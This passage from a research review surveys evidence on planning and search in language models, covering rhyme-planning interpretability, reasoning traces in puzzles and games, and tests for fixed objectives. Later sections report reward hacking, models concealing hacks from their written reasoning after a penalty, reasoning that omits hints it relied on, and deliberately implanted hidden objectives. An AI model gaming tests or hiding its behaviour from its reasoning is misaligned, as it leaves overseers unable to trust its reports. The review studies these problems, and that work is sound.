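In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a whole upcoming paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the blank line before it. In one method, they copied the activations into the same model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the paragraph's meaning, which a decoder turned back into text.

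The two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph, compared with 0.20 for a model given only a blank prompt and 0.50 for one given the paragraph's first five tokens. The activations therefore held roughly as much information as five tokens of text. When the researchers tried to recover an outline of the whole response, they often got the general subject but few details.

Pochinkov and colleagues count information about upcoming text as a plan if they can decode it from the model's activations before the model writes that text. But much of the upcoming text can also be predicted from the earlier text, so a fairer test is whether the activations improve on predictions made from the earlier text alone.

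Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, compared probes trained on activations with predictors that used only the text. In stories from four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, they labeled about 23,000 events by whether each changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. Using the activations at the end of one event, the probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than overall frequencies did. But they beat the text-only predictors only on the next event. For later events, the probes may have found only what a careful reader could have guessed.

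Jung and colleagues also tried steering models along a probe's direction. In OLMo-3.1-32B, strong steering raised or lowered the share of events that changed relationships. In a pilot on Gemma-4-31B, they could not control this share, even though probes had worked best on that model.

### The carrot and the rabbit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published the best-known evidence that a language model plans. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's computation into features, each of which ideally stands for one recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active on the newline token, before the model wrote any of the second line.

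When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit." The middle of the line changed along with the ending, as it must if the model plans backward from the final word. In another test, they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

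The evidence covers few cases. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) points out that the comparison of different positions used a single poem. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a closed model, so outside researchers had to look for the same mechanism in open models.

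### Steering 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method that doesn't need a transcoder. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they had Claude write 105 first lines and used 85 of them to calculate steering vectors. To move a couplet from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they compared the average activations at the end of lines with each sound:

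$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ing}})$$

They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and let the model write the second line. In most models, steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines had the original one. For example, Gemma2 9B normally followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

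To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Only the remaining words of the second line could guide its choice. In every model, the new word had the original rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering toward a different rhyme, the new word had that rhyme at similar rates. Steering also changed whether models wrote "a" or "an" before the answer to a question. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

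A line can pass this test even if the model prepares only its last few words. "Bathed in a golden" points strongly to "light", but the model could have chosen that phrase halfway through the line. The steering vector might also encode meaning as well as sound. Many common words ending in "-ight", such as "night", "light" and "bright", have related meanings, so a vector averaged over lines that end in these words could make the model write about light from the start. The line would then fit the rhyme even if the model hadn't worked backward from it.

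### Why "an" comes before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen found a stronger effect of size in five Qwen-3 models. They used prompts like the one about financial records and checked whether each model wrote "a" or "an". The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Failing to work out the answer doesn't fully explain the smaller models' errors. In a similar task about how many dogs remained, models below 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

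The researchers then used transcoders to find features for the planned word. Ablating these features made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Cases that called for "a" barely changed, probably because a model that isn't planning writes "a" anyway.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly, because the two words go together. They repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained, and the effects were much weaker. The planned word must therefore work partly through other features that choose the article, which is good evidence of backward planning across one intervening word.

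The researchers found much less planning over a whole line of poetry. They collected 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and boosted the features for another couplet's rhyme sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in up to 40% of cases, so these models were planning forward.

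Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the models also planned backward, choosing earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. They removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then steered the model toward the new rhyme while it filled in the gap. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both kinds of line, so the words written under steering had apparently done little to make that rhyme more likely.

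In most couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model seems to write much of the second line before it starts on the rhyme. Near the end, features that roughly represent "near the end of a line of poetry" become active. They direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the rhyme sound. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word becomes active slightly earlier, such as one for "night" before the model writes "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen call these planning abilities "piecemeal" because the model uses different mechanisms for articles and couplets and may learn one without the other.

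### Where the rhyme is stored

If a model looks back at the first line when it needs a rhyme, it has no need to store a plan at the newline. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used activation patching to see which models do. In one test, the first line ended in "fright" in one prompt and in "fear" in the other. They ran the first prompt with activations from the second at a single token and counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear". These are the average rates over five such pairs when they patched every layer at that token:

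| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui tested 14 models, and only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. When they patched one layer at a time, the effect at the newline peaked at 63% in layer 33. Patching the last word stopped working around layer 30, so the information had moved from the last word to the newline. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 moved most of it. Patching only the path through those heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the peak effect.

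These numbers are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 lines for each. The rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Still, this imprecision is much too small to explain the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models.

Ma and Rui had also trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the newline. In the largest model of each family, the probes worked much better there than at the first word of the second line. Patching shows that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly use the rhyme information present at the newline. From the probes alone, a researcher would have concluded that these two models also had a plan there.

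Jacopin looked for the newline mechanism in four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the newline strongly affected the start of the next line rather than the rhyme at its end. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, while the rhyme stayed the same. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the injected word and "out" fitted the poem's own rhyme.

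The transcoder features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also patched the newline's complete activations in Gemma 2 2B, replacing them with those from a poem that differed only in the last word before the newline. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without patching. Jacopin describes the newline plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, since larger models may work differently. The patching result is consistent with Ma and Rui's finding that small models take the rhyme from the last word rather than the newline.

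### Planning and improvising in one model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it promoted a word that came later and if suppressing it early changed the next token, changed at least one token on the way to the later word, and removed that word from the output.

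No feature passed the test. The features for "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote the word. Some of the features that led to it responded to sounds, and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". The model seems to have combined these clues to find the rhyme at the last moment, whereas Claude had planned for it in advance.

Nainani and colleagues then applied their test to 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. It was planning in 13 and improvising in 11, and they couldn't classify the rest. In one problem, the model sorted a list of pairs by the second item in each, using the code `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature for the "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1".

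This is weaker evidence than a changed rhyme. Once the model has closed the bracket, that "1" no longer fits the code, whatever the suppressed feature represented. Any intervention that changes how a program continues will remove many of the later tokens. In a couplet, the model still has to finish the line, so the researchers can check whether it ends on the word or sound they chose.

### Why planning looks both universal and rare

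Maar and colleagues call planning universal, while Hanna and Ameisen find that even their 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do, because Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In the other models, they got their results by steering at the last word of the first line.

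In one of Ma and Rui's couplets, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the second begins "and hoped that". When they replaced the activations at "fright" with those at "fear", the model finished the second line with "someone would appear". This is forward planning by Maar and colleagues' definition, because a change before the second line altered its last word in a predictable way. But the model might only have stored the first line's ending and retrieved it when producing the rhyme. The patch would then have changed that stored ending rather than a plan for the second line.

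Patching the newline instead could distinguish these explanations. An effect there would show that the model had copied the rhyme to the newline before it started the next line. It still wouldn't show backward planning, since the model might not use the copy until the last word. Backward planning would mean that the model wrote "someone would" because it led to "appear", and a single couplet can't show whether it did that or wrote the phrase for other reasons and then chose "appear" because it fit.

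The two tests of backward planning also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, which could push the new rhyme into almost any line and hide small differences between lines. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test would detect even a little preparation in the last few words. If models usually prepare only those few words, they should pass Maar and colleagues' test and fail Hanna and Ameisen's. This is probably the best explanation of the results for most open models, and it would also fit the "in the night" features.

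Size explains only some of the variation, because Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the newline and Gemma2 9B does. Training may put little pressure on models to plan. When a model learns from text that contains "an accountant", it is given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", even if it would have written "a". The same kind of shortcut kept networks from learning to look ahead on star-shaped graphs. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could create more pressure to plan, since a model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

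### A larger Claude model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) revisited the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the newline mentioned a rhyme ending in "rabbit".

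Such descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers tested this one. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. With enough steering at the newline, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

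The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the newline's activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. The plan in Opus 4.6 may be spread over several tokens or matter most at a different layer. The steering result is some evidence that a larger model also plans its rhymes, but it comes from a single couplet. Anthropic published that couplet in 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training.

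### From a planned word to a search

The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are the closest these studies come to finding candidates in a search. Both were active before the line began, and suppressing one led the model to use the other. But every language model gives some probability to many possible next words, and having several possible last words may be no different. In a search, the model would also have to estimate what kind of line each ending would allow and choose between the endings on that basis, and none of these studies found such a comparison.

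The injected words give a small reason to doubt that the models check their planned endings. "Green" and "mouse" don't rhyme with the first lines of their poems, yet the models often wrote toward them. A model that checked for a rhyme should have rejected them, unless the intervention was strong enough to override the check. In one programming problem, the version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning had features for two competing ways to continue a formula, and it followed the wrong one. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for that continuation, the model wrote the correct formula. Before that, it seems to have followed the stronger signal without checking where each continuation would lead.

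The Sokoban agent did more than this. When one of its routes ran into a wall, its representation of that route weakened all the way back to the box. A similar test for a language model would use an ending that rhymes well but that no sensible line could lead to. If the model searches, the features for that ending should fade before the model starts to write the line.

The planned words are also only a short way ahead. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, their probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than word frequencies did. How far ahead a model plans may depend on what the task requires. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks trained on strings from an artificial grammar mostly held information about the next few tokens, while networks trained to find paths held information about much later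 ones. Few words in an ordinary sentence depend on the exact word eight tokens later, so deciding on that word early would help a model little. For plans longer than a line or so, a language model can write out its reasoning and read it back.

At least in the few models that plan backward, a planned rhyme represents an outcome that the model's choices depend on. But the outcome is one word, such as "rabbit", and the plan serves no purpose after the line ends. The need for a rhyme also comes from the prompt, since a request for prose wouldn't require one.

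## Search written out in a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, often contains a search that anyone can read, whereas researchers need probes and patches to find a search inside a network's activations. Companies train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought, some of them thousands of tokens long.

### Getting past the depth limit

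In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares a model's written reasoning to a scratchpad. The model does the first step of a problem, writes down the result, and reads it back as input for the next step.

Writing out intermediate results gets around a limit seen in Othello-GPT, where the early layers working on one move couldn't use what later layers had computed for the move before. The token chosen at the top layer becomes input at the bottom, so early layers can use results from later layers once they are written down. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore do up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. However, each pass sends back only one token, so the model has to write down anything it will need again, such as the position on a board.

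Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, used the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles and a gap fill a three-by-three grid. The player slides tiles into the gap until they read 1 to 8 in order, with the gap in the last corner. One of their examples starts with the rows 1 3 6, 4 _ 2 and 7 5 8, where the underscore marks the gap. To score a position, we can count how many squares each tile is from its place and add up the counts, which gives 6 here. An invented chain of thought for this puzzle could read as follows:

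| Text | Part of the search |
|---|---|
| "I can move 2, 3, 4 or 5." | Generating candidates |
| "Moving 2 or 5 lowers the distance to 5. Moving 3 or 4 raises it to 7." | Predicting and scoring the results |
| "Try 5, then 8. That gives 1 3 6, 4 5 2, 7 8 _, with a distance of 4." | Following one candidate further |
| "Now I can only undo that or move 2, and both raise the distance." | Evaluating the line |
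| "Go back to the start and try 2 instead." | Backtracking |
| "2, 6, 3, 2, 5, 8 puts every tile in place." | Following another candidate to the goal |
| "Answer: 2, 6, 3, 2, 5, 8." | Choosing by the result |

A hand-coded program can also run the search and use the model only for parts of it. In Tree-of-Thoughts, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the model proposes several next steps and rates each position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", while a standard search algorithm decides which branches to extend. A reasoning model has to propose steps, rate positions and choose branches itself.

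### Search trees from a board game

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured such searches in four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a grid of four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four wins. The researchers had 27 language models play 1,404 games. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models with complete chains of thought, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B.

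GPT-5 turned each of 9,696 chains of thought into a tree, recording every first move considered in the text, the expected replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. A person made trees by hand for 140 of the same texts. GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly in 75% of these cases, and most of the mismatches were small.

Models with bigger search trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also did better at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Both settings use the same parameters, so the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement. The number of first moves a model considered predicted its win rate. Once the researchers accounted for that number, looking further ahead made no measurable difference.

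The models' deepest lines averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, counting both players' turns. An earlier study of people playing the same game estimated that they looked 4 to 6 moves ahead, with experts looking further than beginners. The two ranges aren't directly comparable because that study inferred people's searches from their choices.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the models used the deeper parts of their trees. Suppose move A leads to a position that looks worth 5 points, but the opponent's best reply cuts this to 1. Move B leads to a position that looks worth 3, and the best reply cuts this to 2. A player who uses the whole tree picks B, while a myopic player, who scores only the position right after the first move, picks A. The myopic rule predicted choices better for all 13 models with enough data. When the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule alone predicted the model's choice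 on 1,236 turns, and the full-tree rule alone did so on 512. In the study of people, the full-tree rule had predicted choices better.

In three models, the researchers also deleted parts of the chain of thought and had the model choose again:

| Text deleted | Turns on which the move changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
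| Final decision and the longest discussion of another move | 0.0–1.2% |
| As in the second row, but keeping paragraphs that consider only first moves | 2.5–4.5% |

So the text affects the choice, but deleting the deeper moves from it hardly changes the choice. I think this is weaker evidence of myopia than it looks. A paragraph that names only the first move may contain a verdict, such as "this looks strong", that the model reached by looking further ahead. The last test would then keep the verdict and delete only the reasoning behind it. The fitted rules are better evidence, although they depend on a simple formula for scoring positions. With a more general formula, deeper moves still got no weight in ten models but got some in the other three.

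A player that looks only one move ahead is still searching if it lists several moves, scores the position after each and picks the best. These models seem to do that, and also to write out longer lines of play that have little effect on which move they choose.

### Losing track of the board

Errors matter more in the 8-puzzle, because a solution can take up to 31 moves and one illegal move invalidates it. Schepanowski and Ling gave 50 random puzzles to GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-Thinking, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which could run code. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% when the prompt included worked examples of a search that scored moves by distance. No other model solved more than 8%. With feedback and up to three more attempts, GPT-5-Thinking reached 68%, but its solutions averaged 49 moves when 21 would have been enough.

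Many attempts failed because the model lost track of the board. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro backtracked, abandoning several lines of moves and writing "There is an error in my reasoning. Let me trace again." But it had already slid a tile diagonally, which the rules forbid. It was proposing and revising moves while getting their results wrong.

To rule out illegal moves, Schepanowski and Ling listed the legal ones and asked for one move at a time. No model solved any puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board every time. The researchers conclude that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. However, the prompt allowed only a single number as the reply, and each request contained just the current board, the legal moves and the previous move. A model therefore had no record of its earlier plans or of all the boards it had visited. Because the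 test also removed the scratchpad, it is poor evidence about what the models can do with one.

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) suggests that a model's early plans are unreliable because the text it generates keeps changing its context. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B write lists of 60 random people's heights and tried to predict later numbers from earlier activations. Predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the lists grew, and became almost perfect for Qwen. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan that shifts at first and then settles. But a list also becomes easy to predict if it falls into a repeating pattern, and the task gave the models nothing to search for.

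All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier. By December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Such work probably requires trying approaches and dropping those that fail. But a coding agent can run its program to see what happens, and a proof checker can reject a bad step. These tools supply the accurate predictions and checks that the models lacked in the 8-puzzle. The successes therefore show that models can search well with tools, but not how well they would search alone.

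### How training strengthened backtracking

People sometimes write down a mistake, notice it and start again, so a model trained to predict human text will occasionally do the same. Reinforcement learning (RL) can make this common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the model writes a whole solution, a checker or another model scores it, and training makes successful solutions more likely.

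Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include backtracking, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 30% for the rest. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its success rate, the share with backtracking rises to 18% after one round, even without any reward for backtracking itself.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made this effect widely known in 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1. The company trained an early version by rewarding it for correct answers and for following a required format, without worked examples of reasoning. As training went on, the model wrote longer chains of thought in which it rechecked its steps and tried other approaches.

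Other researchers have taught search more directly. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Searchformer, which learned to imitate the standard search algorithm A* on Sokoban puzzles and then to solve them in fewer steps. It also describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned a format for reflecting and exploring alternatives before RL improved its use of that format. Because researchers chose the search procedure in both cases, DeepSeek-R1 is better evidence that training can favor search without anyone asking for it, although the model had already learned from human text what backtracking looks like.

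*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that RL with checkable answers has a provable advantage over imitating solutions when a model must learn to backtrack efficiently. One likely reason is that clean solutions contain no mistakes to recover from. Similarly, the network trained on perfect taxi routes learned little about handling detours.

### Does the text decide the answer?

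A chain of thought could contain a search while something else determines the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the written text. Researchers often test this by adding a misleading hint to the prompt. In an example from the paper, the model switches to the hinted answer, but its reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research showing that reasoning models mention relying on such hints less than 20% of the time.

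A model can use a hint in a single forward pass without writing anything down, but it needs written reasoning to solve a problem that takes more steps than it has layers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites consistent findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A written search is therefore most trustworthy on problems that the model can't solve without it.

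*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning and the correctness of its answer, so a wrong answer isn't a reliable sign of unfaithful reasoning. However, models were less certain of answers that depended more on steps they hadn't stated as support.

Training can also remove signs of a behavior from a model's written reasoning without removing the behavior, which can mislead anyone who reads only the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. As Cheng (2026) quotes it in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the report found that words related to hacking became 61% less common, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention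 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

New architectures may move more of the search out of the written reasoning. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's Astra model improves performance but reveals less of the model's thinking. The technique is reportedly "recurrent depth", in which a network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token, much as the Sokoban agent does before each move. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

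### Where the objective comes from

When a reasoning model solves a puzzle, it does search, often visibly, but its objective usually comes from the prompt. Schepanowski and Ling's prompt specified the final arrangement of the tiles, and Chen and colleagues' prompt explained how to win. Given a different arrangement, a model could work toward it with the same procedure. A model's errors also tend to vary more between attempts as its reasoning gets longer.

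Reward hacking is an exception, because the model searches by a criterion that the request didn't supply. For example, when a programmer asks for working code, the model may search for ways to merely pass the tests. It probably learned that criterion in training. If the same criterion guided its searches across many kinds of task, regardless of the prompt, it would be much closer to the persistent objective in the classic account of a mesa-optimizer.

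## Tests for a fixed objective inside trained models

A model that hacks its reward might be pursuing a fixed objective that would also guide it in other tasks, or it might have a habit that only one kind of task triggers. The same question arises for systems that don't search.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a model holds a fixed objective, a researcher would have to find something inside it that represents the goal and can be changed. Changing it should redirect the model's behavior in many situations, including some unlike its training. Otherwise, the objective should stay the same even when the model's instructions change.

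Changing a model's current target is different from changing its objective. The maze planner that heads for a flag represents both the flag's position, which differs between mazes, and the aim of reaching the flag, which stays the same. If a researcher edits the position, the planner goes to another square, but it heads for the flag again in the next maze. To change the objective, the researcher would have to make the planner head for something else, such as corners, in every maze. Most experiments so far have edited something like the position.

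A thermostat would pass all these tests, so a model could pass them without doing any search.

### Agents that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the video game CoinRun. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

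Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that always runs right will hit many coins by accident. In a replication in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

An agent that runs to the end of the level could be heading for the wall there or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the system's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall and hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. The part that chose moves and the part that estimated reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

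In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them.

Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue the wrong goal without being a mesa-optimizer, and that they didn't show their agents were mesa-optimizers. An agent would run past the coin in the same way if it followed the heuristic "go right and jump over whatever is in the way", which doesn't involve comparing alternatives.

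Their formal definition of a wrong goal also depends only on behavior, specifically on whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing some goal than if it is following an arbitrary policy. In their test on a small grid, a path to the square where the goal used to be was about 8 million times more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal, but a lookup table that produced the same path would get the same score.

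More varied training largely prevented the failure. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped a great deal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to reach coins wherever they were placed. As with the red doors, the original agents seem to have learned an easy goal that their training levels didn't distinguish from the right one.

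### A maze network with more than one goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to reach cheese that was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this network with the cheese placed elsewhere. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the top-right corner.

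The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A formula based on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. Walls make straight-line distance a poor measure of the effort needed to reach the cheese, so this looks more like cheese-seeking triggered by nearby cheese than like planning that weighs effort. The result fits shard theory, whose co-author Alex Turner supervised this study.

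A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. The researchers found 11 that track the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze and checked whether the mouse's most likely move at the split changed. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

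"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" shows that setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. This didn't always work, especially for squares far from the mouse's usual route to the top right. Moving the actual cheese redirected the mouse more reliably, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

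The network therefore has a representation of a goal that researchers can edit to redirect it in many mazes, much like the Sokoban agent's representation of its targets. But these edits changed only the cheese's apparent location.

Mini and colleagues came closer to changing the goal itself with two steering vectors. One was the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, though often this only had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the other vector drew the mouse toward the top-right corner. Applying both vectors at once produced both effects, which suggests that the two goals depend on partly separate mechanisms and that neither goal controls the whole network.

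### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues also tested how the language model GPT-OSS-20B represents its goal, in the same experiment where it sometimes picked up a useless key. The model saw the whole grid as text and reasoned before each move. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. So, unlike the CoinRun agents, it wasn't relying on moving in one particular direction.

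The researchers trained probes to read the grid from the model's activations just before and just after it reasoned. A small nonlinear probe identified about 75% of squares correctly before the reasoning and 60% after. It located the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it was much less accurate about walls. A linear probe did far worse, so some of this success may come from the nonlinear probe's computation.

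Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. Its accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% before the reasoning to 66.5% after. But for sequences of five or more moves, it was more accurate with the activations from before the reasoning. It got the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. By the end of its reasoning, the model seems to hold more information about its next move and less about the grid and the rest of the route.

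Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its inaccurate map. Among the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map they decoded. They take this as evidence that many failures came from a faulty map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some wrong moves will be right on an inaccurate map by chance, which weakens this evidence. Overall, the model's moves fitted the decoded map slightly less well than the real grid.

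Patching in activations from a grid with the goal elsewhere changed the model's moves only when every layer was patched at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result doesn't reveal where the model stores the goal.

The prompt supplied the goal, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model has a goal of its own. The closest thing to one was the model's preference for a useless key. When two routes were equally short and one contained the key, the model collected it in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

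### Objectives that researchers put there

Researchers can also give a model an objective on purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others trained a model on invented documents about which answers get high scores from reward models, the networks that score another model's answers during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, report that the model then generalized to giving such answers. This shows that a language model can hold such an objective, but not that ordinary training produces one, since the researchers chose the objective and built the training data around it.

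Researchers can also check a measurement by testing it on models trained to have a known objective. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader that scores its work, one to please its users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Their method mostly identified which was which, although the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers caution that such brief training probably instills surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

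### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues designed the method to distinguish models that do what their developers or users want from models that do what they expect the grader to reward. The two kinds normally behave alike, and differ only when what the grader rewards conflicts with what developers or users want. Stating such a conflict in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognize the test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants.

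Researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one version of the documents, the grader preferred one way of writing Python code and users preferred another. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy wrote code the way its documents said the grader liked, the models were putting the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to describe both preferences because models trained only on the grader's might infer that users wanted the same thing.

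The researchers tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used RL to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws, two at a time. They tested each of the six pairs with three features of coding style and two versions of the documents, which required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

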